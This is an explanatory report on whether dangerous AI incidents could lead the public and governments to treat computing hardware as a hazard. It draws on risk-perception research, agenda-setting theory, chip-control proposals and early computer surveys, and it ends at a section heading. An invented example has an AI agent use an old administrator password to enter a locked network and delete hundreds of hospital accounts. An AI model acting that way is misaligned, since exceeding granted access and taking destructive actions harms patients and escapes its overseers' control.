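# Public perception of computing as a hazard: how attitudes toward hardware could shift after dangerous AI incidents

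## What would it mean to treat computers as a hazard?

Computing hardware consists of the chips that do the calculations, the machines built around them, and the buildings that house those machines in bulk. In most countries people buy and sell it about as freely as furniture. Some researchers and legislators see artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason to question this. The most capable AI systems need large amounts of specialised hardware, and a system that can run a computer network can also damage one. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. After a bad enough incident, the public and governments might stop seeing chips and servers as ordinary goods and start asking for licences, inspections or bans.

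### Hazard and risk

Safety specialists use "hazard" more narrowly than most people do, to mean something that can cause harm. Risk is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. In one example from EFSA's *Hazard vs. risk*, a public guide from the European Union's food safety agency, thin ice on a lake is a hazard and skating on it is a risk. CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk*, from Canada's workplace safety centre, notes that some dictionaries define one word by the other, which helps explain why people confuse them.

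The difference between hazard and risk matters in law. *Risk vs. Hazard* (Löfstedt, 2012) describes a European argument, going back to the early 1970s, over whether to restrict a chemical because of the harm it can do or to estimate first how likely and how severe that harm is. According to *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017), a commentary on a related article by Löfstedt, the hazard-based approach decided the fate of two important chemicals on the European market.

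Computers fit the idea of a hazard awkwardly because their effects depend on the software they run. A chip is not harmful in itself, as a poisonous mushroom is, and the same chip can be used to forecast weather or break into a bank. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes a closer comparison, likening AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium and data centres to enrichment plants, because the output of each can serve safe or harmful ends. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since capable AI models have many more uses than enriched uranium and chips emit no radiation for border guards to detect. So calling computers a hazard is mostly a claim about what the hardware lets other people, or other systems, do.

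The public might come to see computers as a hazard, or policymakers might, and either group could do so first. A legislator can vote to control chips without thinking them dangerous to live near. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that three chip measures might be included in the annual US defence bill. The concern was China's access to chips from Nvidia, a leading American chip designer. A month later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) covered a separate motive, preventing harm from AI, which could lead to quite different rules. It is therefore hard to infer from a new chip law that voters fear chips, or to predict a law from polls that show public worry.

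### Which computers?

"Computers" covers at least four kinds of hardware, and almost nobody proposes to treat them all alike.

Personal devices are the phones, laptops and home computers that most people mean by the word. Their chips do a bit of everything.

Gaming graphics cards are add-on boards that draw the pictures in video games. Drawing pictures and running AI both require many simple calculations at once, so researchers began training AI systems on graphics chips around 2010 to 2012. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that one top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to the tests used to compare models.

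AI chips are processors designed for large-scale AI work and normally installed in data centres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as chips that are fast at the calculations AI needs and slow at others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts their price at tens of thousands of dollars each and notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The share has surely risen since, because the rush to buy them came later.

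A data centre is a building full of servers. Not all data centres do AI work, and many handle email, payroll and hospital records. Those built for AI can hold tens of thousands of AI chips wired together.

An AI model needs this hardware both for training and for running once trained. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips working together. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute (processing power) came from using more chips, and the rest from better chips and longer training. Producing a single answer takes far less compute than training, but models serve millions of users, and Sastry and colleagues estimate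 that most AI compute goes to running models.

AI is harder to control through hardware because training a model and running it are separate steps. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without training it, and a small enough model will run on a gaming card.

### A ladder of treatment

The law already treats goods with very different degrees of suspicion. Countries differ in the details, but the steps look roughly like this.

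| Treatment | What the law asks | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good | Nothing beyond the general rules of trade | A chair |
| Safety-tested good | The maker must meet a technical standard; the buyer does nothing | A toaster |
| Registered good | The owner must put the item on an official list | A car |
| Licensed good | The owner needs permission before getting it | Dynamite |
| Prohibited good | Nobody may make or sell it, with narrow exceptions | Asbestos insulation, in Europe |

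As of late 2026, personal devices are on the second step. Makers have to show that a laptop won't give its user a dangerous electric shock or interfere with nearby radios. Those tests don't cover the software it might run, and in that respect the law treats a laptop like the chair.

Gaming cards fall into the same category, at least for a buyer at home. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that American export controls (rules requiring government permission to send a good or technology abroad) targeted data-centre chips, not consumer ones. They also warned that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough to blur the distinction between the two.

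How strictly AI chips are controlled depends on the buyer. An American company can buy as many as it can pay for, while a Chinese company faces tight restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the US government was allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, and that Congress was close to barring the next generation for at least 18 months.

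The middle step, registration, is still mostly a proposal for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and rates it feasible in the near term. It might also be cheap, because *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips, in a limited number of large data centres, and already keep records for export rules, whereas laptops would be much harder to register.

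Data centres resemble licensed goods in that they need permits, but a planning permit shows little about whether officials consider the machines inside dangerous. Planning decisions ordinarily depend on land, power, water and noise, as they would for a warehouse or a factory. Local campaigns against data centres combine complaints about several of these issues.

### Controlling the thing or controlling the act

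A quarry company needs a licence to get explosives, even if it has a spotless record, because of the harm explosives can do. This is control of the object, meaning rules on making, owning, selling or moving a thing, whatever it is used for. Arson law is an example of control of conduct, meaning rules on what people or companies may do with a thing they are free to own. It punishes people for burning down houses but doesn't stop anyone from buying matches and petrol.

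Controlling the object burdens every careful owner for the sake of a few bad ones, while controlling conduct mostly works only after the damage is done. Governments have often preferred to penalise harm once it has occurred. Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to governing AI through hardware, call compute controls "often a blunt tool". They would reserve such controls for harms so large that no culprit could compensate for them. Explosives meet a modest version of that test, and whether AI chips do depends on how much damage one thinks AI could cause.

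The clearest proposal to control the object combines the two approaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so. Its core rule, which governs conduct, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues would rather base the limit on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they count operations instead.

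Enforcement of the rule would rely on controlling chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, chips released in 2022, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would update the register of chips every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

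The threshold of 16 H100s follows from how fast the chips run. At half their top speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate they reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, enough to require monitoring, in about a week, and 10<sup>24</sup>, enough to be banned, in about two years. A small owner could therefore just manage a monitored run, but a banned one would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no households, and Scher and colleagues say that a few old games consoles would not trigger it. Their plan would also leave the chips in private hands. On the ladder, it would put large clusters somewhere between registered and licensed, while laptops stayed where they are. They concede that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

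### One incident, several culprits

An invented case shows why it matters what people blame. A hospital hires a billing contractor, which uses an AI agent to tidy up the hospital's user accounts. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers by itself to finish a task. When the agent reaches a locked part of the network, it gets in with an administrator's password from an old file. It then deletes several hundred accounts that look unused, but the ward computers and the pharmacy depend on them. For eleven hours, staff cannot open patients' records, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

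The user is the easiest to blame, since the contractor gave the agent far more access than the job needed. Breaking into computers is already illegal, and the hospital can sue. But criminal law usually requires intent, and the contractor only meant to do some tidying. Legislators might therefore add a new offence of running an agent recklessly, which wouldn't require anyone to change their view of computers.

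Others will blame the company that built the agent and sold it without checking how it behaves when it is denied access. The legal response that fits this view is a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in the US Senate that contains one. Courts can punish both users and companies, so they are grouped here as a single target, the company or user behind the system.

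If people conclude instead that the model is dangerous no matter who sells it, they will want power over the model itself. The same Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. That bill covers only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it would not apply to the hospital's case if the contractor's agent ran on a cheaper one.

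People could also blame the hardware, since the agent could not have run without AI chips in a data centre. That would lead to registers of chips, licences for large clusters, and perhaps a way to switch chips off remotely. The closest American bill is the Chip Security Act. The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would require exported chips to include some means of checking whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The bill is meant to prevent smuggling and would not have helped the hospital. Licensing the data centre might not have helped either, since a licensed operator could have been running the agent.

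Before people blame the chips, therefore, somebody has to persuade them that the other targets are out of reach. Haydn Belfield, a lead author on the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, made roughly that case when it came out. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* announcement, Belfield said that governing models once they are in use could be "like chasing shadows", and urged regulators to look to compute instead. The argument sounds far-fetched in the hospital case, where everyone knows the contractor's name, but it would sound less so if nobody could trace the agent to an owner.

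## Why do some accidents lead to fear and new laws while others do not?

The number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to how much fear and regulation will follow. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged that the escaped radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues contrasted the accident with smoking, driving without a seat belt and indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas), well-documented dangers that drew relatively little public interest.

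Safety planners have tried to model the social cost of an accident as N<sup>α</sup>, where N is the number of deaths and α is a constant. If α is greater than 1, one accident that kills 100 people counts for more than 100 accidents that kill one each. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein observe in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that no formula based on deaths alone would have predicted the reaction to Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time. Psychologists have tried to explain such reactions by the kind of danger involved, while political scientists look more at what campaigners, officials and industries do once people are alarmed.

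### How researchers measured fear

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, opened the field with *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr used historical records of deaths and benefits for several common industries and activities, and assumed that society had found a tolerable balance by trial and error. The risk people accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit could justify about eight times the risk. People also seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) calls Starr's paper "good bad" because its flaws provoked others to do better. One flaw was the idea of voluntariness, which would class a car ferry trip as involuntary although nobody forces the passengers aboard.

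In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people directly about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon, and some members' husbands. Those who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others from there, so a 20 meant twice as risky. Participants also estimated how much safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable.

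Everyone then scored each item from 1 to 7 on nine traits:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
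- whether a mishap is likely to be fatal

Many of these scores are correlated. When people rate a hazard as voluntary, for example, they also tend to rate it as controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groupings, reduced the nine traits to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is the degree to which a hazard seems catastrophic, deadly, uncontrollable and frightening at a gut level. Unfamiliarity, also called "unknown risk" in the literature, is the degree to which it seems new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

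Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review in the journal *Science*, extended the map to 81 hazards and 18 traits. It also reported that League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the original 30 items, while members of a business club put it eighth and professional risk assessors put it 20th. Sjöberg objects that the group of assessors was very small and made up of generalists, who could hardly be experts on every technology in the list.

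An earlier report on the same comparison, *Rating the Risks*, helps explain the gap. The assessors' ratings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year, while ordinary people's ratings did so only moderately. When participants estimated deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's safety study at the time had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Many participants were therefore picturing a much bigger disaster than the official worst case, and they gave that possibility a lot of weight.

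### Nuclear power and household machines

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the original study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The order of the 30 risks had changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new rankings. These are the average scores for nuclear power, cars and home appliances.

| Trait, scored from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Home appliances |
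|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.99 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.19 | 4.41 | 5.03 |
| Kills many people at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.44 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 5.28 | 2.56 | 1.78 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 2.88 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 3.85 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.26 |
| *Overall risk (lowest-ranked item = 10)* | *64* | *50* | *19* |

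Nuclear power and appliances differ most on the traits that make up dread. Participants rated appliances as far safer than nuclear power, even though they thought people understood the risks of appliances slightly less well. So not knowing how a machine works does not seem to make people afraid of it.

The evidence that unfamiliarity causes fear is weaker than textbook accounts suggest. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unfamiliarity, but by 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items on unfamiliarity while remaining near the top on dread. Across all 30 items in 2013, perceived risk rose with dread and fell with unfamiliarity. When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated the individual traits, newer hazards scored as riskier, but so did hazards that were well understood by the people exposed to them. The theory puts newness and ignorance in one factor, yet they might have opposite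 effects on perceived risk. That result comes from nine overlapping traits and only 30 items, so it could easily change with a different list.

None of the 30 items was a computer. The closest evidence is a 1999 Swedish survey by Sjöberg and a colleague, which had a representative sample and a response rate of about 66%. Respondents were very positive about computers and thought the risks of information technology mainly affected other people. This view is common for smoking and drinking, which people think they can control, but Sjöberg had rarely found it for a technology. If people felt the same about AI chips, they would see them more like appliances than reactors. But people can't control the risks from a distant data centre by taking precautions such as choosing a better password.

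How low household machines rank also varies between countries. *A comparative analysis of risk perception in Hungary and the United States* found that Americans saw more risk in 84 of 90 hazards, while Hungarians worried relatively more about everyday ones, including electric appliances. Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic (1990), in *Risk Perception in Poland*, asked 140 Poles about 40 hazards, including shortages of basic goods and political tensions, and again found that people judged hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. The Poles rated nuclear power less extremely than people in earlier studies had. People in different countries thus seem to judge hazards by similar traits but disagree about which hazards have them.

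People do not always want to restrict what they fear. Slovic and colleagues reported that the more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted strict regulation. Participants in the 1978 study also wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated highest. The 2013 study, however, found no significant link between risk ratings and desired reductions. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet on average participants wanted almost no reduction in that risk. The sample was small, and "how many times safer should this be?" is a strange question to answer, but the handgun result still counts against assuming that frightening objects will be tightly controlled.

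### How alarm spreads and sticks

Such ratings describe what people think on an ordinary day. To explain what happens after an accident, Kasperson and colleagues compared the process to an amplifier, which can turn a signal up or down.

The process begins with a "risk event", such as a leak, a crash or a report of contamination. Few people experience it directly, so most learn of it from scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends. Everyone in this chain alters the message. They notice only part of the information, interpret it, draw conclusions about the danger and weigh those conclusions against their values. They then discuss the danger with people they trust, decide whether to tolerate it or do something about it, and act in ways that become news for other people.

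Kasperson and colleagues identify several features of the information that can increase alarm. Heavy coverage can do so even when it is balanced, because repeated stories keep attention on one danger and remind people of earlier failures. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anybody understands the problem. Dramatic reports, such as the warnings that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor at Three Mile Island within two days, make an event easier to remember. Words and images also bring up associations, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy.

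People also treat an accident as evidence about future accidents, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand roughly how trains crash. A small mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more concern if people conclude that nobody is in control. Unfamiliarity with a technology may therefore do little to frighten people before an accident, but make them read much more into the first one.

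The effects can reach people and firms that had nothing to do with the event. After bacteria contaminated a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of it. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales from all producers fell by more than 25%. Reactions can also add to the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

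The cheese case shows how a technology or place can acquire a stigma, a bad image that leads people to avoid it. After an event vividly links the thing with harm, people stay away and sales or property values fall, which others may take as a further reason to stay away. Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, became a name for pollution in general. Blame for the cheese spread from one country's producers to the product itself, and something similar would have to happen before one AI company's failure damaged the reputation of chips.

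Sjöberg doubted that information technology would ever become stigmatised, partly because people see it as irreplaceable. Someone put off by one cheese can buy another, but giving up computers would mean giving up much of ordinary life. This reasoning applies less well to a particular data centre than to phones, because people living near the data centre may think it could go somewhere else.

Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open how long a stigma lasts. The framework is useful for deciding what to examine, but it is a poor basis for forecasts. Its main weakness is that it allows for alarm to either grow or shrink, so almost any outcome fits it afterwards.

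### Objections from Sjöberg and from cultural theory

Sjöberg's main complaint about the psychology is that Fischhoff and colleagues averaged everyone's scores for each hazard before looking for patterns. Averaging cancels out individual quirks and errors, so a simple model fits the averages very well. When researchers used individual scores, dread and the other traits explained about 20% of the differences in perceived risk, compared with 60% or more for the averages. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* puts the figure at perhaps 15% for people's demand that somebody reduce a risk.

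Sjöberg also thinks people may report dreading nuclear power because they have already judged it dangerous, rather than judging it dangerous because they dread it. The classic studies could not settle this because they asked about dread and risk at about the same time. They also left out the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which was a strong predictor of perceived risk in Sjöberg's own surveys and seemed to account for some of the effect of dread.

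In reply to the point about averages, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the usual factors explain individuals better than critics had supposed. The most recent replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), had 382 participants and an updated list of hazards that included online fake news. It found both factors in the averages but only modest support for them in individuals' answers.

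Averages are of little use for predicting whether a particular voter fears nuclear power, but they are a reasonable measure for studying why reactors alarm a country more than appliances do, because that question compares hazards rather than voters. The doubt about cause and effect is more serious. If dread only reflects a judgement that people have already made, a technology's high dread score won't explain how people came to dread it.

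In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that communities choose which dangers to worry about, and that these choices help defend their way of life. For example, people who distrust large companies and oppose steep inequality will find industrial pollution especially alarming, while people who value free enterprise will see more danger in regulating it. According to the review *Cultural Theory and Risk*, this theory explains why risks become politicised, whereas psychological accounts still start from the individual.

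Slovic and colleagues answered that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it can't settle every question. Sjöberg was harsher on the cultural theory of risk and saw only flimsy support for it in the data. In surveys, people's cultural outlooks have typically explained no more than 5–10% of the differences in perceived risk, less than the traits Sjöberg had already judged inadequate. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* tries to save the theory by adding psychological mechanisms that link people's values to their beliefs about risk, but acknowledges that this departs from what Douglas and Wildavsky had in mind.

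Even a weak version of cultural theory implies that an accident will alarm some people more than others, and that those it alarms least may already have reasons to oppose new rules.

### From alarm to law

Most policies change little in most years. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), counted news stories and congressional hearings over several decades on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They found long quiet periods broken by bursts of attention and change. During a quiet period, a small circle of officials, companies and specialists runs the policy, helped by the subject's favourable public image. Critics gain influence by changing that image, or by taking their case to a court, a state government or another committee where the circle has less influence. Each success attracts more critics, so change can come quickly once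 it starts.

Such bursts can start without an accident. The close-knit group around American nuclear power had begun to break up before Three Mile Island, and press coverage had already turned critical. Long runs of data make this theory one of the better-supported in the field. The data are good evidence that bursts occur, but they don't show when the next one will come, and the original study covered only the United States.

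In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that push a problem onto the political agenda. He examined news coverage and congressional testimony on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention often jumped after an event, but what Congress then discussed depended on who was already organised. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for research and safer building. No comparable group did this for hurricanes, and the discussion kept returning to disaster relief.

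One of Birkland's cases shows that a seemingly sudden law can follow years of debate. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had already been arguing for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and had long been deadlocked over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The spill made further delay very hard to defend, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. In the terms used earlier, the act controlled conduct by making polluters liable for more of the damage, and controlled the object by phasing in double hulls for tankers.

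John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why having a draft ready matters so much. Kingdon drew on 23 case studies and 247 interviews, conducted in the late 1970s with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. Problems, proposals and political moods seemed to develop separately. Specialists worked on their favourite solutions for years, often before the problem that would make those solutions popular appeared. When a problem became urgent while the political mood was right, a "policy window" opened, and whoever had a proposal ready could push it through. These windows closed quickly, sometimes because people felt that something had already been done.

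A proposal does not have to fit the problem very well. The Chip Security Act, for instance, is meant to stop smuggling, but its sponsors could offer it after an AI accident because it already exists. Kingdon's interviews are good evidence of how insiders thought policy worked, but they come from one country half a century ago and don't show how often a policy window opened and no law passed.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how public alarm can reinforce itself. People tend to think an event is likely if they can easily recall examples. Suppose a few residents say that a waste site is making children ill. Neighbours who know nothing about chemicals take the residents' concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming heartless. News coverage of the growing concern makes the danger easier to recall, and some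 campaigners and politicians deliberately encourage the process. Kuran and Sunstein explain the alarm over Love Canal this way, and see it as a main cause of the 1980 federal law on cleaning up toxic waste.

Kuran and Sunstein regard such waves of alarm as a source of bad law and would give experts more power to resist them. Kasperson and colleagues had already rejected the idea that social reactions distort some "true" level of risk. The disagreement is about whether public alarm contains information that a count of deaths leaves out. Sometimes it obviously does, as when people have good reason to suspect that a plant's managers are hiding something. Laboratory experiments support the claim about memory, but the evidence for the full cascade comes from a few case studies, and Kuran and Sunstein chose cases where they thought the alarm was excessive.

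Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that a misfortune becomes a political problem when people come to see it as somebody's doing, so alarm alone is not enough. A causal story is the accepted account of what caused a harm and who or what is to blame. Stone sorted these stories into four kinds, and the invented hospital outage from the previous section can fit any of them.

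| Kind of story | What people believe | The hospital outage told this way |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody guided events or wanted the result | An old password file turned up at the wrong moment |
| Intent | Somebody wanted the harm and caused it | The contractor meant to damage the hospital |
| Inadvertence | Somebody acted on purpose but did not foresee or want the harm | The contractor gave the agent far more access than it needed |
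| Mechanical cause | Somebody's purpose worked through a machine, or through people acting like one | The developer built the agent to finish its task whatever stood in the way |

People who want a law argue that the harm was not an accident, while those who might have to pay defend the accident explanation. None of these explanations naturally leads people to blame the chips. For that, campaigners would need a mechanical explanation, in which large clusters of chips do harm no matter who runs them. Stone's article uses examples to make a good case that people fight over causes, but it doesn't measure how often winning that fight changes the law.

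Some evidence suggests that AI incidents can prompt demand for new laws even without a known culprit. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from the news. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses from those companies, even though their involvement was known. The strongest demand for legislation seemed to follow incidents in which neither the maker nor the user of the AI was known, most of them involving deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of a person's face or voice).

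Perhaps people ask for a new law when there is nobody to sue. That would fit Belfield's argument for focusing on compute when models are too hard to track down. But deepfakes also cause particularly personal harm, which could explain the demand for new laws equally well. The database depends on what journalists report, and Richards and colleagues warn that its patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

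People who want a new law after an accident usually have to act before public attention fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what it would have to give up for one, and gradually loses interest. Downs thought this most likely when the problem hurts only a minority, when many other people benefit from the arrangements that cause it, and when it stops being exciting. Agencies and programmes created at the height of concern can outlast it, so brief attention may still have lasting effects. The essay is about American environmental politics and uses no systematic data. Its stages are easy to recognise in hindsight, and not every issue passes through them.

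### A checklist of drivers

These theories suggest seven things to look for after an accident. The evidence ratings in the table are judgements about the research described above.

| Driver | What to find out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Do people see the danger as catastrophic, deadly and beyond their control? | Well supported for fear, mixed for wanting new laws |
| Unfamiliarity | Does the accident make people think that nobody understands the technology? | Plausible only; weak as a cause of everyday fear |
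| Identifiable victims | Can the public see who was hurt? | Plausible only |
| An agreed cause | Do the main parties accept the same account of what went wrong? | Plausible only, from arguments and case studies |
| A proposal already drafted | Does somebody have a bill or a set of rules ready? | Well supported, mainly by American interviews and cases |
| A target that is easy to find | Could officials locate whatever the law would control? | Plausible only, with some evidence against |
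| Weak or divided opponents | Have those who usually block change lost allies or public respect? | Well supported, mainly by American case histories |

Identifiable victims are on the list because campaigns so often use them, but the research on their effect is thin. Most of the experiments ask people to give money to one named person or to a larger group. Lee and Feeley pooled such experiments in a 2016 review and found only a small average effect. An effect on donations also may not carry over to support for new laws. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do, which suggests that a victim's power could matter as much as being identifiable.

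Officials may find something to regulate even when they cannot find the culprit. For example, the makers of a deepfake may be impossible to trace, while the company hosting it is easy to locate. Failure to find the culprit could increase demand for a law, which would then apply to whatever officials can inspect. Data centres might therefore face new rules after an accident they did little to cause, although this is a guess.

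No study described here tested all seven together, so nobody knows how much each one matters or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Case studies also tend to start from accidents that led to fear or new laws. Even if a proposal was ready before every famous law, that is weak evidence that readiness matters unless one also counts the accidents after which a proposal was ready but no law passed. Birkland's work partly avoids this problem by covering whole classes of disaster.

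The checklist works best when applied separately to the hardware, the model, and the company or user. In the hospital case, the patients are easy to identify, the contractor is easy to find, and Congress already has draft bills aimed at AI companies and their models. The chips are easy to find too, but an eleven-hour outage is unlikely to make anyone dread a server, and a campaigner would struggle to explain what the chips did wrong. On these drivers, the contractor and the developer face a much greater risk of public fear and new laws than the owner of the data centre does.

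## Have people and governments seen computers as dangerous before?

Governments and the public have both seen computers as dangerous before, mostly for different reasons. From the 1960s on, surveys found people uneasy about machines that seemed to think, kept files on them or might take their jobs. Over the same decades, Western governments restricted sales of fast computers abroad because the machines could help design nuclear weapons. One interpretation is that public alarm led to rules on how computers were used, while military rivalry led to restrictions on the machines themselves. This fits much of the record up to 2000, but several episodes fit it badly.

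### What the early surveys found

In May 1963, when few Americans had ever seen a computer, interviewers asked a cross-section of 3,000 Americans what they thought of the machines. Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, described the results in *The Computer's Public Image*, a 1966 article in the trade magazine Datamation. Most people admired computers and expected them to help business, science and the space programme. Lee also found an underlying unease, which had less to do with losing jobs to automation than with the idea of a machine that could think for itself.

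In *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970), Lee named these two beliefs the "beneficial tool of man" and the "awesome thinking machine". They were independent, so people who were enthusiastic about computers were about as likely as anyone else to find them unsettling. This is unusual. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks in it.

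Unease was rarer among people who knew computers better. Among college-educated people without technical training, Lee found less of it in those who had some contact with data processing through work or friends. It was almost absent among people who used the machines directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, concluded that the anxiety was a passing phase. In the Datamation article, Lee doubted that the finding would hold once ordinary people encountered programs that could adapt and hold a conversation.

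The link between contact with computers and calm about them calls for caution, because people who already liked computers may have taken jobs near them, and the computer industry had an interest in treating fear as ignorance. Larson (2023), in *Computer Center Sabotage, 1968–1971*, a history of attacks on university computers, recalls the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's complaint that this argument protected the industry from criticism, because if only experts understood the machines, only experts could object to them.

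In 1971 AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, and *Time* magazine surveyed about a thousand adults by telephone. A notice in the journal *Computer*, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), appears to describe the same survey, and its title gives the main finding. In the survey, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed.

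Four years later, the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing repeated some of the questions in its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Only 37% of adult respondents agreed that computers dehumanise, and 50% disagreed. The magazine called this a positive shift in attitude, but it may just have asked different people. It reported that its 843 respondents lived in the United States and Germany, and that about a third had training or experience in computing, a far higher share than in the general public of the time.

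In a June 1971 survey of 1,030 people, published by the Government of Canada (1972), only 14% said that computers could think like humans. Far more had practical worries, with 70% expecting computers to cause unemployment or to make serious errors because they ignore human factors. Only 47% thought computers would bring a higher standard of living. These results are consistent with Lee's claim that the idea of a thinking machine carried a strong emotional charge, since a belief can do that without being common.

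By the end of the 1970s the main worry was privacy. *Public Concerned About Privacy* (1979) summarised a survey by the pollster Louis Harris in which two out of three Americans were concerned about computer data banks in business and government, and wanted practical rights over the records kept on them. In January 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported on what was probably the same survey. Sixty per cent thought computers had improved the quality of life, and slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, so some people must have believed both. Lee had found a similar mix of approval and fear in 1963, though the fear then was not about privacy.

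### Attacks on computer centres

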